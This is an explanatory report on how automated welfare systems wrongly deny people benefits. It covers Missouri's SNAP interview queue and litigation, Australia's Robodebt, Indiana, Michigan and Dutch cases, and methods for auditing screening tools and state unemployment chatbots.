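Holmes has throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, and had no internet access or reliable transport. She rang three times in January 2022 to ask for a form and could not get through, so she paid a relative to drive her to an office, where she applied. When the department rang two days later, the call never connected her to anyone. The next day she rang the centre, heard that 472 people were ahead of her, and waited two hours without reaching anybody. The day after that, 692 people were ahead of her. In February the department refused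 her application because she had not been interviewed. Her benefits were approved in March 2023, after she sued. The department did not dispute that she had been eligible when she applied.

The department refused almost 60,000 applications in 2023 because the applicants had not been interviewed. Some of them may have lost interest or found out they were not eligible. But when the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the department the names of just over three dozen people who were having difficulty, it promptly arranged their interviews. This suggests that many others lacked only a way to reach staff.

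The judge, Douglas Harpool, ruled that the department had broken federal SNAP law because eligible people were losing benefits through no fault of their own. He also ruled that it had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He found that applicants had a legal interest in food assistance, that the risk of wrongly refusing them was high, and that refusing them on day 30 regardless of their efforts was arbitrary. He ruled that the department had violated disability law as well. Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy, had written on a form that he could not understand the letter and needed help, but he got none. The department kept no log of such requests.

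Harpool ordered monthly reports on wait times, calls turned away, callers who hung up and refusals for lack of an interview. These four measures are a good minimum for any agency with a telephone queue. The reports also had to explain any change in definitions that would prevent comparison between months, a sensible precaution after "deflected" became "redirected". The court's own figures show why definitions matter. The court put interview refusals at more than half of all denials in July 2023, but elsewhere it referred to half of all applications in one month. If an agency refuses 500 of 1,000 applications, 250 of them for lack of an interview, interview refusals make up 50% of denials but 25% of applications.

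A year later, *Holmes v. Bax* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2025) found no progress. In March 2025 the interview line turned away 50,488 calls, and the court put the share of denials for lack of an interview at 48.22%. Harpool ordered the state to answer 90% of callers within 20 minutes and to stop denying people who had made reasonable attempts to get an interview, which included calling the interview line more than once and being turned away. The telephone system already asked callers for a case or Social Security number before it sent them to the interview queue, so the department should have been able to check who had called. By September 2025 the share of denials for lack of an interview had fallen to 37%, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (National Center for Law and Economic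 Justice, 2025).

Missouri appealed, arguing that the plaintiffs had suffered no harm because they all now received benefits, as Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* reported. Judge Shepherd (2026), in *Holmes v. Bax*, rejected that argument for Holmes and Davis, whose refusals were still in effect when they sued. But the appeals court upheld only part of the 2024 ruling, reversed the rest, cancelled the injunction and sent the case back. The case is therefore more useful to an evaluator as a record of how a queue can end claims than as settled law.

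The state's problems continue. In *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP*, Cunningham (2026) reported that applications were rising while approvals fell, and that advocates wondered whether extra paperwork was keeping out eligible people. Counts at each step between application and approval could show whether it was, which the totals alone cannot.

### How failed calls create more calls

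Daw and colleagues built their model of Missouri's call centre because the usual planning formula, Erlang-A, treats callers who hang up as gone for good, when people seeking food assistance usually ring again. The formula therefore counts each abandoned call as relief for the queue, and an agency that relies on it will hire too few people.

The model tracks callers after they leave the line. Some who hang up ring back within hours, others after several days, and some never do. Callers who get through may have to ring again because a document is missing, and those who are approved return months later to renew. To simplify the mathematics, the model treats callers as a continuous flow rather than as individuals, which is a reasonable approximation for a large call centre.

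Suppose, as a simpler example, that 1,000 new people ring each day to ask about applying, staff can deal with 700 callers a day, and 80% of those who do not get through ring again the next day.

| Day | Calls | Not served | Ring again tomorrow | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,240 | 540 | 432 | 108 |
| 3 | 1,432 | 732 | 586 | 146 |
| 10 | 2,039 | 1,339 | 1,071 | 268 |
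| Eventually | 2,200 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |

The number of calls, T, stops changing when T = 1,000 + 0.8 × (T − 700), which gives T = 2,200. From then on, 300 people give up every day. None of them has filed a claim, so the agency issues no refusals. In Missouri, by contrast, most callers to the interview line had already applied, and the computer refused them on day 30.

The centre is short of capacity for 300 callers a day, and every extra 100 it can serve each day eventually cuts daily calls by 400. A manager who looks only at the call log would see 2,200 calls and 700 answers, and might conclude that the centre needs three times as many staff. Raising capacity to exactly 1,000 would match the number of new callers each day, but the 1,200 people left over from the first day would gradually give up unless the centre also added temporary staff.

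The shortage of capacity determines how many callers give up, however persistent they are. If 90% of unserved callers rang again instead of 80%, the line would settle at 3,700 calls a day, and 300 people would still give up each day. If only half rang again, it would settle at 1,300 calls, with the same number giving up. Persistence does determine which callers give up, and people who pay for calls by the minute, or who cannot spend two hours on hold at work, are likely to be among the first.

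The same result follows from the equations of Daw and colleagues for an overloaded centre:

people lost = λ − S × γ / (γ + δ)

Here λ is the number of new callers a day, and S is the number of calls a day that end in an approval or renewal. Recipients leave the programme at rate γ and ring to renew at rate δ. The fraction is the share of successful calls left for new applicants after renewals. Suppose S is 2,800 and the average recipient renews three times before leaving. A quarter of the successful calls, or 700, then go to new applicants, so with 1,000 new callers the centre loses 300 people a day. If the state required renewals half as often, the share would rise to 40%, or 1,120 calls, and the shortage would eventually disappear without new staff.

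The weakest part of the model is its evidence on repeat calls, because Missouri's data did not track them. Daw and colleagues inferred them from the plaintiffs' histories and from patterns in daily call numbers. The number of calls on a given day depended on the numbers one to two days and seven to nine days earlier. This fits people ringing back, but it could partly reflect weekly routines, such as busy Mondays. An agency that asks for a case number at the start of each call can settle the question by counting how many different people rang, how often each tried, and how many stopped before anyone answered.

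## What Robodebt and other inquiries found

Missouri's computer system rejected applications for food assistance on day 30 if no interview had taken place, whatever the reason. Australia, Indiana, Michigan and the Netherlands also ran systems in which a preliminary step led to a loss unless the person affected managed to prevent it. For each system, an evaluator can ask which step was not yet officially a decision, who had to act to stop it from becoming one, and what evidence of failure existed before the main investigation.

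| System | Step that was not yet a decision | Who had to act | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Letter asking someone to check their past income | Current or former recipient | The department's own warnings about its method; debts that fell to zero on review |
| Welfare automation, Indiana | Request for documents or a telephone interview | Applicant or recipient | Unanswered calls, unprocessed documents, falling enrolment |
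| MiDAS unemployment system, Michigan | Questionnaire about a possible discrepancy | Current or former claimant | A lawsuit by claimants |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | Risk score or suspicion that led to a demand for proof | Parent | An ombudsman's report |

### How Robodebt turned a letter into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, its benefits service, with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017) examined the scheme's online version in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* as acting head of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies.

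The comparison had long produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. In July 2016 the department launched a system that moved most of this work online. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many as before. Part of the saving came from no longer asking employers for records, so people had to find the evidence themselves. Some needed it for jobs they had left five or six years earlier, although the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years.

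The opening letter, which was not itself a decision, told the person about the mismatch and gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. If they did not, the system sent a reminder. If they still did nothing, it spread their pay evenly over the period the employer had listed them as working. When this produced an apparent overpayment, the system issued a debt notice, and no official had to look at the case. At first, the system also added an automatic 10% recovery fee. Unlike the tax office's letter in *Pintarich*, the notice was a formal decision, because social security law let the department use computers to make decisions.

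People had many reasons for not replying. One woman, whom Glenn calls Ms G, had moved house several times, and the letters went to an online government account she had set up only for health insurance. She learned of a debt of A$2,914.20 a few days before she gave birth, and then had a sick newborn in hospital. By the time she could deal with it, the department had passed the debt to a collection agency. After she supplied payslips, staff reduced the debt to A$610.07.

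The department had reason to expect that most people would not reply. In its 2015 pilot, only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures, so at most about one person in five provided anything more precise than those figures.

### Why averaging created debts that nobody owed

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office normally held only a yearly total. Suppose, as an invented example, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker is on one employer's books all year. She works in 13 fortnights and claims nothing for them. In the other 13, she has no work and correctly receives the full benefit.

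| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Pay after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | Irrelevant, as she claimed nothing | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She received exactly what she was due, but averaging gives her a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. The recovery fee would raise it to A$6,435.

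Averaging would not have harmed her if the employer had listed only the fortnights she worked, because her pay was steady during them. The method fails when earnings vary or when the listed employment dates include periods without work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were particularly at risk because the tax year and the academic year differ.

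Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same rules, someone who received the benefit all year and failed to declare A$2,000 earned in a single fortnight was overpaid A$500. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the A$2,000 is about A$77 a fortnight, which is below the A$100 limit, so the calculation shows no debt. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how often averaging made debts too high or too low.

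The department's own guidelines already said that averaging income could give a wrong result if someone's income varied or they worked for only part of the year. Staff were allowed to use averaging only after they had tried every possible way to get the actual figures. The online system made it the normal procedure when people did not respond.

### How letters and the website steered people away from staff

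Letters sent before 20 January 2017 left out the telephone number of the compliance helpline, whose staff knew how the system worked. The number was also hard to find on the website. Glenn found that people therefore rang Centrelink's general lines, where they waited longer and often spoke to someone who could not explain the debt. Staff had instructions to transfer struggling callers to the helpline, but many people's records also carried a note to refer them to their online account.

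A man called Mr R in the report said he did not know how to use the online system and asked to see someone. He said staff told him he could not have an appointment and would have to use a computer without help if he came to an office. A week later an official took him through the review by telephone, and he turned out to owe nothing.

Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. She uploaded bank statements and a contract, but a collection agency still demanded A$5,874.53. When she rang Centrelink a few days later, staff sent her back to the website. Centrelink already had a record that she had left, because it had confirmed this with her employer in December 2010. Staff reduced the debt to zero in January 2017.

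People who replied could still have their income averaged. Mr S, a security guard with irregular shifts, went online and confirmed the tax office's figure for his annual income because it was correct. The system averaged it and calculated a debt of A$3,777.43, which also fell to zero after he gave more detail.

These cases come from complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happened, but other investigators heard similar accounts. The Parliament of Australia recorded evidence to a Senate committee about letters that never arrived, trouble getting through by telephone and a lack of translated material. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the extra demand for help forced the department to hire short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise.

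The 20% "error rate" that journalists reported was the share of people who got a letter, gave an explanation and turned out to have no debt. The department had a partial defence, because Glenn considered it reasonable to ask people about a mismatch and the share had been similar under the manual process. But the figure left out false debts among people who never replied, whose income the system averaged automatically.

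### Why early checks did not stop the scheme

Glenn recommended clearer letters, more help with evidence and a full evaluation before any expansion. He also advised the department to test a large sample of debts. But he concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time. This was right only in the narrow sense that the system did its arithmetic correctly, because an annual income total doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight.

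The department accepted all eight of his recommendations. Two years later, while the scheme was still running, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying them out. An evaluator can make the same mistake with a chatbot by checking whether its answers follow from what the user typed, but not whether the user's input contained enough information to judge eligibility.

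The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the way the department averaged income was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on how to calculate income, according to a summary of the commission's report. The report traces how officials set aside concerns about legality before Cabinet adopted the scheme. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the inquiry identified the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm.

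Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists reviews by version of the scheme, with 220,439 before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the problems were, in Holmes's view, apparent.

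Estimates of the number of people affected vary. *Robodebt*, published by the Australian Greens political party, reports A$1.7 billion in debts against 453,000 people. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, refers to more than 500,000 victims. According to the Greens, the inquiry found that the scheme was meant to save A$1.5 billion but had a net cost of A$565 million.

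The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court found such a debt unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests.

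### What Australia had changed by late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people affected by automated decisions would have a clear way to seek review. Departments would explain the process in plain language on their websites and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

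In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, and committed to a framework of this kind. A new review tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and the same reform revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the review system.

The framework for automation has taken longer. In mid-2026 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead the work, which suggests the main law was still to come. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and generally stop them from automating discretionary judgements.

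It is unclear whether a new law would cover a tool that only advises the public. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from a Senate inquiry into AI, uses a broad definition of automated decision-making that includes systems that recommend a decision or guide an official towards one. That definition would cover a priority score, but it may not cover a chatbot that persuades someone not to claim, because no official has begun to decide anything.

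Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals' rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. A current dispute gives some support to this view. Brookes (2026) reported in October, in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, that severe automated penalties for welfare recipients were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to follow social security policy. The responsible department said it was making the necessary changes to the system and improving staff training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with unfair and unlawful decisions.

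Robodebt differs from screening tools in one important respect, which makes it a weak comparison: it raised debts against current and former recipients and did not screen applicants. Everyone it pursued had a file and, if the system found a debt, a notice to dispute, whereas a person who gives up after a chatbot's answer has neither. The scheme therefore can't show how often advice stops eligible people from applying, but it does show how a step that formally decides nothing can determine the outcome for people who don't respond.

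### Indiana: when a mistake counted as a refusal to cooperate

Indiana's welfare automation is closer to the problem of lost applications because it affected people applying for help as well as those already receiving it. The plan's central idea, which The Nation described as "remote eligibility", was that people would apply online, fax their documents and be interviewed by a private call centre instead of going to a county office. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. IBM processed applications and renewals, but the state kept the power to decide who was eligible, so IBM's work was officially only preparation.

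Drawing partly on the work of the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer describe in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* how call-centre staff often assumed that a mistake on a form was the client's fault and treated it as a failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility. This could lead to a refusal, and the notice did not specify the mistake. Clients who rang to find out spoke to a different operator each time.

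A single missing document was enough for a refusal, even if the applicant had sent it and the call centre had failed to process it. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009. Staff sometimes recommended refusals prematurely because this made their own work look more timely.

One woman missed an interview to renew her benefits because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but lost her Medicaid and then her food assistance. This account comes from the state's lawsuit against IBM, in which the state had an interest in blaming the contractor, but the enrolment figures do not depend on the account.

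Officials had early warning signs. The state introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, and within six months the share of residents receiving food assistance there had fallen by 10%. The state nevertheless added 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 more in May. It halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December.

Wu and Meyer estimated the effect of automation by comparing the automated counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous counties, which were unlike the rest. Food assistance enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years, and probably would have continued to without automation. Enrolment fell, for example by 15% in SNAP after a year, both because fewer people joined and because more people left.

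In a hypothetical county with 10,000 people on SNAP and 90,000 who are not, the estimates for the three years after automation imply that 27 to 45 fewer people would join SNAP in an average month and 74 more would leave. The drop in new enrollments came mostly in the first six months, so an agency that tracked only existing recipients would have missed a substantial part of the early damage.

Those who joined SNAP despite the barriers at entry had past incomes 8.9% lower than predicted from the comparison counties, which suggests that the barriers mainly kept out less poor people. Among those who left, past incomes were 7.9% lower, so renewal removed poorer people. This gives the theory of ordeals some support at entry but counts against it at renewal. However, less poor applicants may still be eligible, and the study does not show how many of those kept out met the rules.

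Those who left were poorer than usual, which suggests that the fall was not mainly due to the removal of people who should not have received benefits. The state had wanted to reduce fraud, so such removals could still explain some of it. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

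Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the system, taking the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case. MiDAS searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers', then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could make a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits.

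The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment. MiDAS also spread some claimants' pay evenly over a quarter, the same error as Robodebt but over a shorter period. Claimants sued in April 2015, while MiDAS was still making fraud findings on its own. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of these, it found that about 93% did not involve fraud.

The Dutch affair concerned childcare benefit, which the tax authority paid in advance and checked later. From 2013 a model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score alone did not disqualify anyone, but parents under suspicion had to prove that they met every condition, and they could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution.

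In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for stopping payments to 232 families on suspicion and taking far too long to rule on their objections. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its treatment of parents. The committee also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

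The Dutch data protection authority had found earlier in 2020 that the tax authority unlawfully used nationality in its risk model. But the tax authority investigated many families because of the childcare agency they used, regardless of their own risk scores. The affair is therefore better evidence of what can happen after a government agency marks someone as suspect than of how much harm the model caused.

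### Warning signs, and the people an inquiry cannot find

In Australia, Indiana and Michigan, the agency or its contractor treated a missing reply as a reason to rule against someone. An evaluator can look for this by measuring the share of cases that end without any information from the person. If the share is high, the evaluator can then check whether the messages arrived and whether people could understand them.

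Another warning sign is a change that makes the person prove something the agency could find out more easily. Australia's department stopped using its power to get payroll records from employers and relied on former casual workers to provide them, even though some of their employers had closed. A screening tool creates the same problem when it asks users to work out their countable income and the agency already holds the figures.

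Low numbers of complaints and appeals are weak evidence that decisions are correct. In the Robodebt pilot, only 2% of people appealed, which the department recorded as below the normal rate. Yet officials changed the result in seven of the first eight appeals they finished, mostly because of slight miscalculations. In early 2017, the department's complaint count was less than 1% of the number of letters sent, partly because staff who corrected a debt often did not record a complaint. Monthly approaches to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose by 87% between July 2016 and January 2017.

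It is also a bad sign if results change once someone reaches a competent official. In Australia, debts fell to zero, and in Missouri, the department promptly arranged interviews for people whose names lawyers had passed on. An agency can test for this by giving some people direct access to staff and comparing their results with everyone else's, choosing them at random because people who complain tend to have the strongest cases.

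These signs are a reason to investigate a system, and especially to delay expanding it, but they don't prove that it is turning eligible people away. All four systems became known because they failed badly, and nobody has counted the systems that set deadlines, reduce staff contact and work acceptably.

Inquiries also rely on the people and documents they can find. The Royal Commission received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Even so, it had no list of people who saw what happened to a friend and decided not to claim the next time they lost a job. Indiana's records show that fewer people joined, but not whether a particular person was refused, gave up while on hold or never called. An inquiry into an eligibility chatbot would have even less evidence, because people who think they do not qualify have no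 reason to come forward.

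## Testing the system's answers against the rules

An evaluator can learn how often a system wrongly finds people ineligible without tracking down the people it turned away. The evaluator invents applicants whose eligibility is known, enters their details into the system and compares its answers with the law. Escher and Banovic did this in 2019 with Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" screening tool, whose source code they had requested but not received. Their method works for most screening tools.

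### The audit in four steps

1. **Generate realistic households.** Escher and Banovic took theirs from the Census Bureau's 2017 survey of Pennsylvania, which contains most of the facts the tool asks for. They estimated the rest, such as a household's total assets, from other surveys.
2. **Run the households through the tool.** A script filled in the pages and saved the results, at an average of 11.5 seconds per household. It used at most ten connections at once and paused when the site slowed down, so that it would not get in the way of real users.
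3. **Encode the legal rules.** A researcher trained in both law and computer science went through hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals. For each benefit, the researcher wrote a short program that takes a household's facts and returns "eligible" or "ineligible".
4. **Compare the two sets of answers.** Each disagreement is a possible error. The auditor then looks for what the affected households have in common, which usually points to the rule that the tool gets wrong.

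Encoding the rules needs the most care, because an encoding mistake looks like a mistake in the tool. Even an official manual can mislead the auditor if it is out of date. Pennsylvania's manual for cash assistance still described a programme that had ended on 1 August 2019, the month before the test.

Some rules also depend on facts that the tool doesn't collect. For example, a household over the ordinary income limit for SNAP food assistance could still qualify after deductions for costs such as medical bills. Escher and Banovic therefore wrote two versions of the SNAP rules. The narrow version left out the deductions, and the wide version counted any household with low enough assets as eligible. The true number of eligible households lies between the two results.

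The method suits rules that have one right answer. If eligibility depends on an official's judgement, the auditor can check only whether the tool explains this and tells people how to claim. Outsiders can't use the method on a full application, because filing invented claims is fraud. An agency could do so on a private copy of its own system.

### What the Pennsylvania audit found

Escher and Banovic submitted 68,983 households to the tool, which classified all of them as ineligible for subsidised child care. At least 3,198 qualified under a strict reading of the rules, which required every parent to have a job or a disability. A looser reading, which allowed for parents about to start work, raised that figure to 4,641. To check that their script was not at fault, the researchers entered ten of the eligible households by hand, and the tool rejected all ten.

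For food assistance, the tool counted the earnings of schoolchildren who lived with their parents, although the rules exclude those earnings. In one family of four, the parents earned $39,000 a year and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit was $41,200, so the family qualified, but the tool rejected them. For cash assistance, it rejected grandparents who were raising grandchildren, although the grandparents' own income should not have ruled them out. It also sent people over 65 to the wrong health insurance programme.

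Other mistakes favoured the applicant. The tool told a family of five with an income of $828,500 that they qualified for free or cheaper school meals, although the income limit was $55,815.

These results come from an earlier version of the site. The state has since given it a new design and web address, as ELRC Region 5's *New Look and Website Coming for COMPASS* announced. The questionnaire is now called "See if you Qualify", according to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *COMPASS Quick Reference Guide* (2024). The redesign may have left the underlying rules unchanged, so an evaluator would need to repeat the audit to find out whether the errors remain.

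The department has also launched a short set of yes-or-no questions on SNAP's new work requirements, described in ELRC Region 5's *DHS Online Screening Tool Helps SNAP Recipients Navigate New Rules*. A wrong result could lead an exempt person to give up on food assistance. This tool should be much easier to audit. If it had ten questions, for example, a script as fast as the one used in 2019 could try all 1,024 possible sets of answers in an afternoon.

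### Why wrong negatives need their own count

The Pennsylvania results show that an overall accuracy rate can reveal little. The percentages below are calculated from Escher and Banovic's counts, using the narrow version of the SNAP rules and the strict reading of the child care rules.

| Benefit | Eligible households | Eligible households told "no" | Share of eligible missed | Overall accuracy |
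|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | 3,198 | 3,198 | 100% | 95.4% |
| School meals | 3,310 | 19 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Food assistance | 21,568 | 497 | 2.3% | 99.3% |

The tool was right about child care 95.4% of the time, but it was no use to anyone who qualified. Its accuracy was high because most households in the state are ineligible, so a tool that always answers "no" is usually right. It was more accurate overall on food assistance (SNAP) than on school meals, but it missed a larger share of the people who qualified. Nearly all its errors on school meals were mistaken "yes" answers. Under the wide version of the SNAP rules, the share of eligible households it missed rises to 22%.

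Overall accuracy also depends on who is in the test. The households in Escher and Banovic's test represented the whole state, including many that were easy to classify because they were far too rich to qualify. People who use a screening tool are probably closer to the eligibility limits, where mistakes are more likely.

An agency should therefore publish the share of eligible people who wrongly get a negative answer. This share is part of the term f in the earlier formula for wrongful de facto denials. The agency should report mistaken positives separately.

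### How many cases an audit needs

Finding no wrong negatives in a few dozen eligible cases is weak evidence that a tool rarely makes them. If the true rate of wrong negatives is r, the chance that n randomly drawn eligible cases all get a correct answer is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make this even less likely, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

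| Eligible cases tested, with no errors | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same result for all but the smallest samples. One error among the 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even if the test finds no errors, the system could still do real harm, because 1% of the 40,000 eligible users in the earlier example is 400 people a year.

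All 300 cases must be eligible. In Pennsylvania, only 4.6% of the test households qualified for child care, so an auditor sampling at random would have needed about 6,500 households to find 300 that did. An agency could save effort by using claims it has already approved, but those files leave out anyone the tool turned away, and it may have turned some people away because their circumstances were unusual.

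A random sample can also miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose a tool rejects every grandparent raising a grandchild, and they make up 0.5% of eligible people. A random sample of 300 eligible people has a 22% chance of including none of them. The auditor should therefore add at least one case for each exception in the rules, but leave these cases out of the error rate estimate because they aren't random.

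### An audit of unemployment chatbots

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, searched US states' websites for chatbots that could help people claim unemployment insurance, and found them in 25 states. They asked each chatbot how to file a claim, what documents a claimant needs, and whether someone who quit a job over health problems could be eligible. Fourteen gave useful help with filing, eight with documents and six with the health question.

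States had praised some of these systems. Georgia had reported that its chatbot correctly identified requests 99% of the time, but recognising the topic of a question is much easier than answering it, and the chatbot could not tell the researchers which documents they needed. New York's chatbot had won an award but answered none of the three questions.

Many of the failures would only have wasted a claimant's time, but some could have led people to give up on claiming. When asked about documents, New Jersey's chatbot replied that the federal benefits created during the pandemic had ended, which could make a user think no benefit was available. Colorado's answer to the health question included a warning that quitting without good cause just to get benefits is fraud and can lead to criminal penalties. An eligible person who had left work because of illness might well decide not to risk a claim.

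The audit's scoring was sometimes too harsh. Texas's chatbot passed the researchers straight to a human agent, which the audit did not count as a helpful answer, though it may have been the best response for someone with a complicated case.

The five chatbots that appeared to use language models answered all three questions well. Ho and colleagues then gave them a harder set, including sums and dates. This table is based on the ten questions listed in the article's appendix, although the article itself refers to eleven.

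| State | Correct | Incorrect | Impossible to verify | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florida | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each chatbot made one clear error, but the errors would have affected claimants very differently. The researchers described to Florida's chatbot a claimant who had earned $7,000 in the base period, the 12 months of past earnings that count towards a claim, including $3,000 in the highest quarter. The chatbot correctly explained that the total had to be at least 1.5 times the highest quarter's earnings, or $4,500 in this case, but wrongly concluded that $7,000 was not enough.

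Mississippi's chatbot made the earnings rule sound easier to meet than it is, which would encourage some people to file claims that fail. Indiana's gave the job-search requirement as three activities a week when the state requires two, which adds to claimants' burden but does not imply that they are ineligible. Michigan's counted the wrong four quarters of earnings, which could help or hurt a claimant depending on when they had worked.

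Ten questions are too few to estimate any of these chatbots' error rates, since even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of 26%. The results also apply only to the versions the researchers tested. When they first tried Indiana's chatbot in August 2024, several of its answers contradicted the state's handbook, but in the later audit it was one of the two best.

The chatbots are hard to compare with the staff who answer the phones because, as Ho and colleagues report, there is no public data on how accurately call centres answer questions about unemployment insurance or SNAP. Agencies can collect such data, as the IRS does. IRS reviewers score a random sample of recorded calls, and in 2023 the agency reported that 91.4% of its answers on tax law were accurate. In 1987, government auditors found that 38% of its telephone answers were wrong or incomplete.

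### Adapting the method to chatbots

Escher and Banovic's four steps still apply to a chatbot, but the auditor has to turn each household's facts into messages like those people send, which makes the test larger in several ways.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot wrongly rejects a particular applicant in one conversation out of ten. Testers would have a 10% chance of seeing the error in one run, 65% in ten runs and 96% in thirty. Repeating a case shows how consistent the answers are, but it does not replace testing more cases, because running thirty households ten times each still tests only thirty households.

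A real applicant is more likely to write "my hours got cut, can I get help with food?" than to list her income and deductions. The auditor should write some cases this way, hold back an important fact, such as childcare costs, until the chatbot asks for it, and record whether the chatbot asked or answered without it. Some messages should also contain a mistaken belief. Ho and colleagues insisted to the five newer chatbots that anyone dissatisfied with their job can quit and still collect benefits, and none of the chatbots agreed.

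A chatbot's cautious first answer can become a firm "no" later in the conversation, so it helps to test follow-up questions. A useful one is "so is it worth applying?", because many users will want to know this and the chatbot has to either give a definite answer or explain how to get a ruling.

Florida's chatbot works in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, and California's works in seven languages. The auditor should run the same cases in every language a chatbot offers, because a good result in English is weak evidence about the others. People who speak each language every day should write the test messages.

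The auditor then has to score both the accuracy of each reply and what it would mean for the applicant. For an eligible person, the scores could be as follows.

| Reply | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Says or implies that the person does not qualify | Wrong negative | Florida's mistake about $7,000 |
| Sends the person somewhere that cannot deal with the claim | Misrouting | Pennsylvania's referral of people over 65 |
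| Declines to answer and offers no way forward | Dead end | New York's request to rephrase the question |
| Is accurate but likely to frighten the person off | Possible deterrence | Colorado's warning about fraud |
| Declines to judge, but links to the form or a member of staff | Safe referral | Texas's transfer to an agent |
| Gives the right answer and explains how to claim | Correct | South Dakota's steps for filing |

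Someone should also open every link. Florida's chatbot correctly explained how to work out the maximum benefit but attached the wrong link, and a score based only on the text would not reflect the error. Some replies will fall between two scores, so two people should score each reply separately and then discuss any disagreements. If they disagree often, the categories need clearer definitions.

### Why a model tested alone can mislead

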